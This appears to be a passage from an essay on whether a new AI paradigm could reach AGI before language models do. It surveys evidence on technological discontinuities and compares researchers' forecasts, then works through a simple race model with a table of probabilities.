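Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued against expecting sudden jumps in AI. He reasons that valuable inventions usually take a lot of work, and that the more valuable something is, the more people are already working on it. A small group is therefore unlikely to get far ahead of a large industry with an idea that takes little work.

Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, all of which people could arguably have invented years earlier. He adds that a million-dollar prize hasn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though the proof may turn out to be short.

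The research group AI Impacts looked systematically for jumps in 37 technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each advanced a trend by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, updated until 2020) also lists 53 smaller or less certain cases. These counts can't show how common jumps are, because the group mostly looked at technologies that somebody had suggested as examples of jumps.

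For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list to get a less biased sample. Judging mostly from their Wikipedia articles, he found big jumps in 12 of them, or 24 percent, including aviation, radar and nuclear weapons. He guessed that a stricter investigation would confirm about four, or 8 percent. Excluding printing, the jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. For technologies that have a jump at all, that is a chance of about 1 percent a year.

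Sempere then adjusted the figures for AI, relying on his judgement. He gave a 30 percent chance that AI will ever have a large and robust jump and, if so, about a 2 percent chance each year. Over ten years this comes to

0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) = 0.055

or between 5 and 6 percent. Without the adjustment for AI, his figures imply about 1 percent.

Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts study replied that the rate for any single technology is probably lower still. A heading such as "robotics" covers many technologies, and a jump in any of them counts. The AI Impacts study had also covered eight of Sempere's technologies. He had marked seven of them as plausibly having big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

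The chance that a new AI paradigm will arrive is far higher than these rates, because one paradigm can displace another without a jump of this size. AlexNet's improvement on ImageNet was about four times the previous year's, so by that rough measure it was worth four years of progress, not a hundred. For Byrnes's forecast to come true, the jump would therefore have to be much larger than AlexNet's, which was decisive in computer vision.

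A smooth trend can still surprise people who aren't watching it. One commenter asked whether progress in shipbuilding had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. A few specialists might follow a new paradigm's steady improvement for years before anyone else hears about it.

### Would laboratories switch while scaling still works?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that companies will delay the next paradigm because they won't risk pursuing one while larger language models keep getting better. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. Progress would then resume where it left off, because the data centres would already exist. In his view, most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and a successor could skip that stage.

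Older computer vision methods seem to have stalled by 2012, just before deep networks overtook them. But recurrent networks were still improving when transformers displaced them, so a method doesn't have to stall before it is displaced. Moonshot AI also built its largest model mainly from linear-attention layers while ordinary transformers were still improving. That was a much smaller risk than abandoning language models, since the company could keep its training data and most of its methods.

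Alexander's claim that a successor could skip the scaling stage also assumes that the successor can use the same chips. If Byrnes is right that it would take very little computing power, it would hardly need the data centres, and a small team could develop it without any large laboratory taking a risk.

### What has changed since the earlier displacements

The field has far more capital than it had in 2012. This should shorten the time a successor needs to mature, since a company could give it huge amounts of computing power as soon as it looked promising. But most of the money now goes into language models, and that spending brings AGI closer by that route. It may even delay the discovery of alternatives. The critic in the 2025 debate cited Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who has said that fundamental AI research is hard to fund. The critic thought that Sutton's fame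 makes it easier for him to get funding, and had the impression that money is especially scarce for people with unusual ideas.

There are also far more researchers now, which may bring the next paradigm sooner, and a large community can test a promising idea within weeks. But most of them work on language models, so the number looking for something radically different may have grown much less.

AI systems now do some machine-learning research. Byrnes expects them to remain useful tools, like programming software and search engines. If they turn out to be better than that, they will speed up work on both language models and alternatives, and it is unclear how that would affect which comes first. A language model that could discover and develop a new paradigm on its own might already meet many people's definition of AGI.

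The last difference clearly works against a successor. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, and attributes it to models trained to reason. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the organisation's overall index in September 2026. A challenger that took two years to match today's best models would still be behind the best models of that time. Convolutional networks similarly held off transformers in vision by improving.

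### The race as arithmetic

A simple model shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose superior paradigms arrive at random at an average rate of a per year, and each takes L years to mature into AGI. Suppose also that language models reach AGI at rate b.

The chance that a superior paradigm arrives before language models reach AGI is a/(a + b), because at any moment the two events compete in proportion to their rates. The chance that language models then fail to reach AGI during the L years the newcomer needs is e^(−bL). Multiplying the two gives

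P(challenger first) = e^(−bL) × a/(a + b)

Three arrivals in 36 years give a = 1/12. If b is 1/10, the second factor is 0.45. The probability that the challenger comes first is then 41 percent if L is one year, 34 percent if it is three years, and 23 percent if it is seven years.

These inputs are illustrative, and b is the most important one to vary. Readers can set it from forecasts made in 2026, since a median wait of m years corresponds to b = 0.69/m. According to Alexander, people who expect language models alone to reach AGI think it is about three to five years away. Byrnes thinks language models alone will never reach it, which makes b zero.

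| Median wait for AGI from language models | b | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.17 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 7 years | 0.10 | 41% | 34% | 23% |
| 25 years | 0.03 | 73% | 69% | 62% |
| never | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most published forecasts are about AGI by any route, so they already include some chance of a successor. Using one directly for b overstates how quickly the forecasters expect language models to reach AGI.

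Changing b affects the result more than changing L does, so Byrnes and his critics could agree about speed and still disagree completely about which kind of AI comes first. L matters more for how much warning people would get.

L also has to match how arrivals are counted. The rate of 1/12 includes only paradigms that had already proved themselves, so L should be measured from the decisive win. A forecaster who measures from the first obscure paper needs a longer L, and also a higher value of a because there are many more such papers. Even inventors can expect this longer period to last many years. In 2024 Yann LeCun said that the research plan he published in 2022 would need at least another decade to produce human-level AI, and probably much more.

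The model gives the chance of reaching AGI first with no time limit. If b is 1/10 and L is three years, a challenger has a 24 percent chance of reaching AGI first within ten years, language models have a 55 percent chance, and there is a 21 percent chance that neither reaches it in that time.

It also treats b as known, which can badly distort the answer. Suppose there is an even chance that language models can never reach AGI, and that otherwise they reach it at a rate of 1/5. The average rate is still 1/10, but with L at three years, the challenger's probability of coming first rises from 34 to 58 percent, because it always wins if language models can never reach AGI. If Alexander is right that laboratories will wait for scaling to stall, the two rates also depend on each other, and a successor would win mainly after language models had stopped improving.

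Not every paradigm better than the transformer would be enough for AGI. If only half were, *a* would fall to 1/24 and the 34 percent would fall to 22 percent.

A successor that reached AGI needn't be brain-like either. It could be another kind of deep network, or a combination of learning and logic. If a quarter of the suitable paradigms were brain-like and all took equally long to mature, the original 34 percent would fall to about 8 percent for brain-like AGI. The quarter is a guess, and closer copies of the brain have not displaced any paradigm so far. Byrnes would choose a much higher share, since the brain is the only general intelligence known to work.
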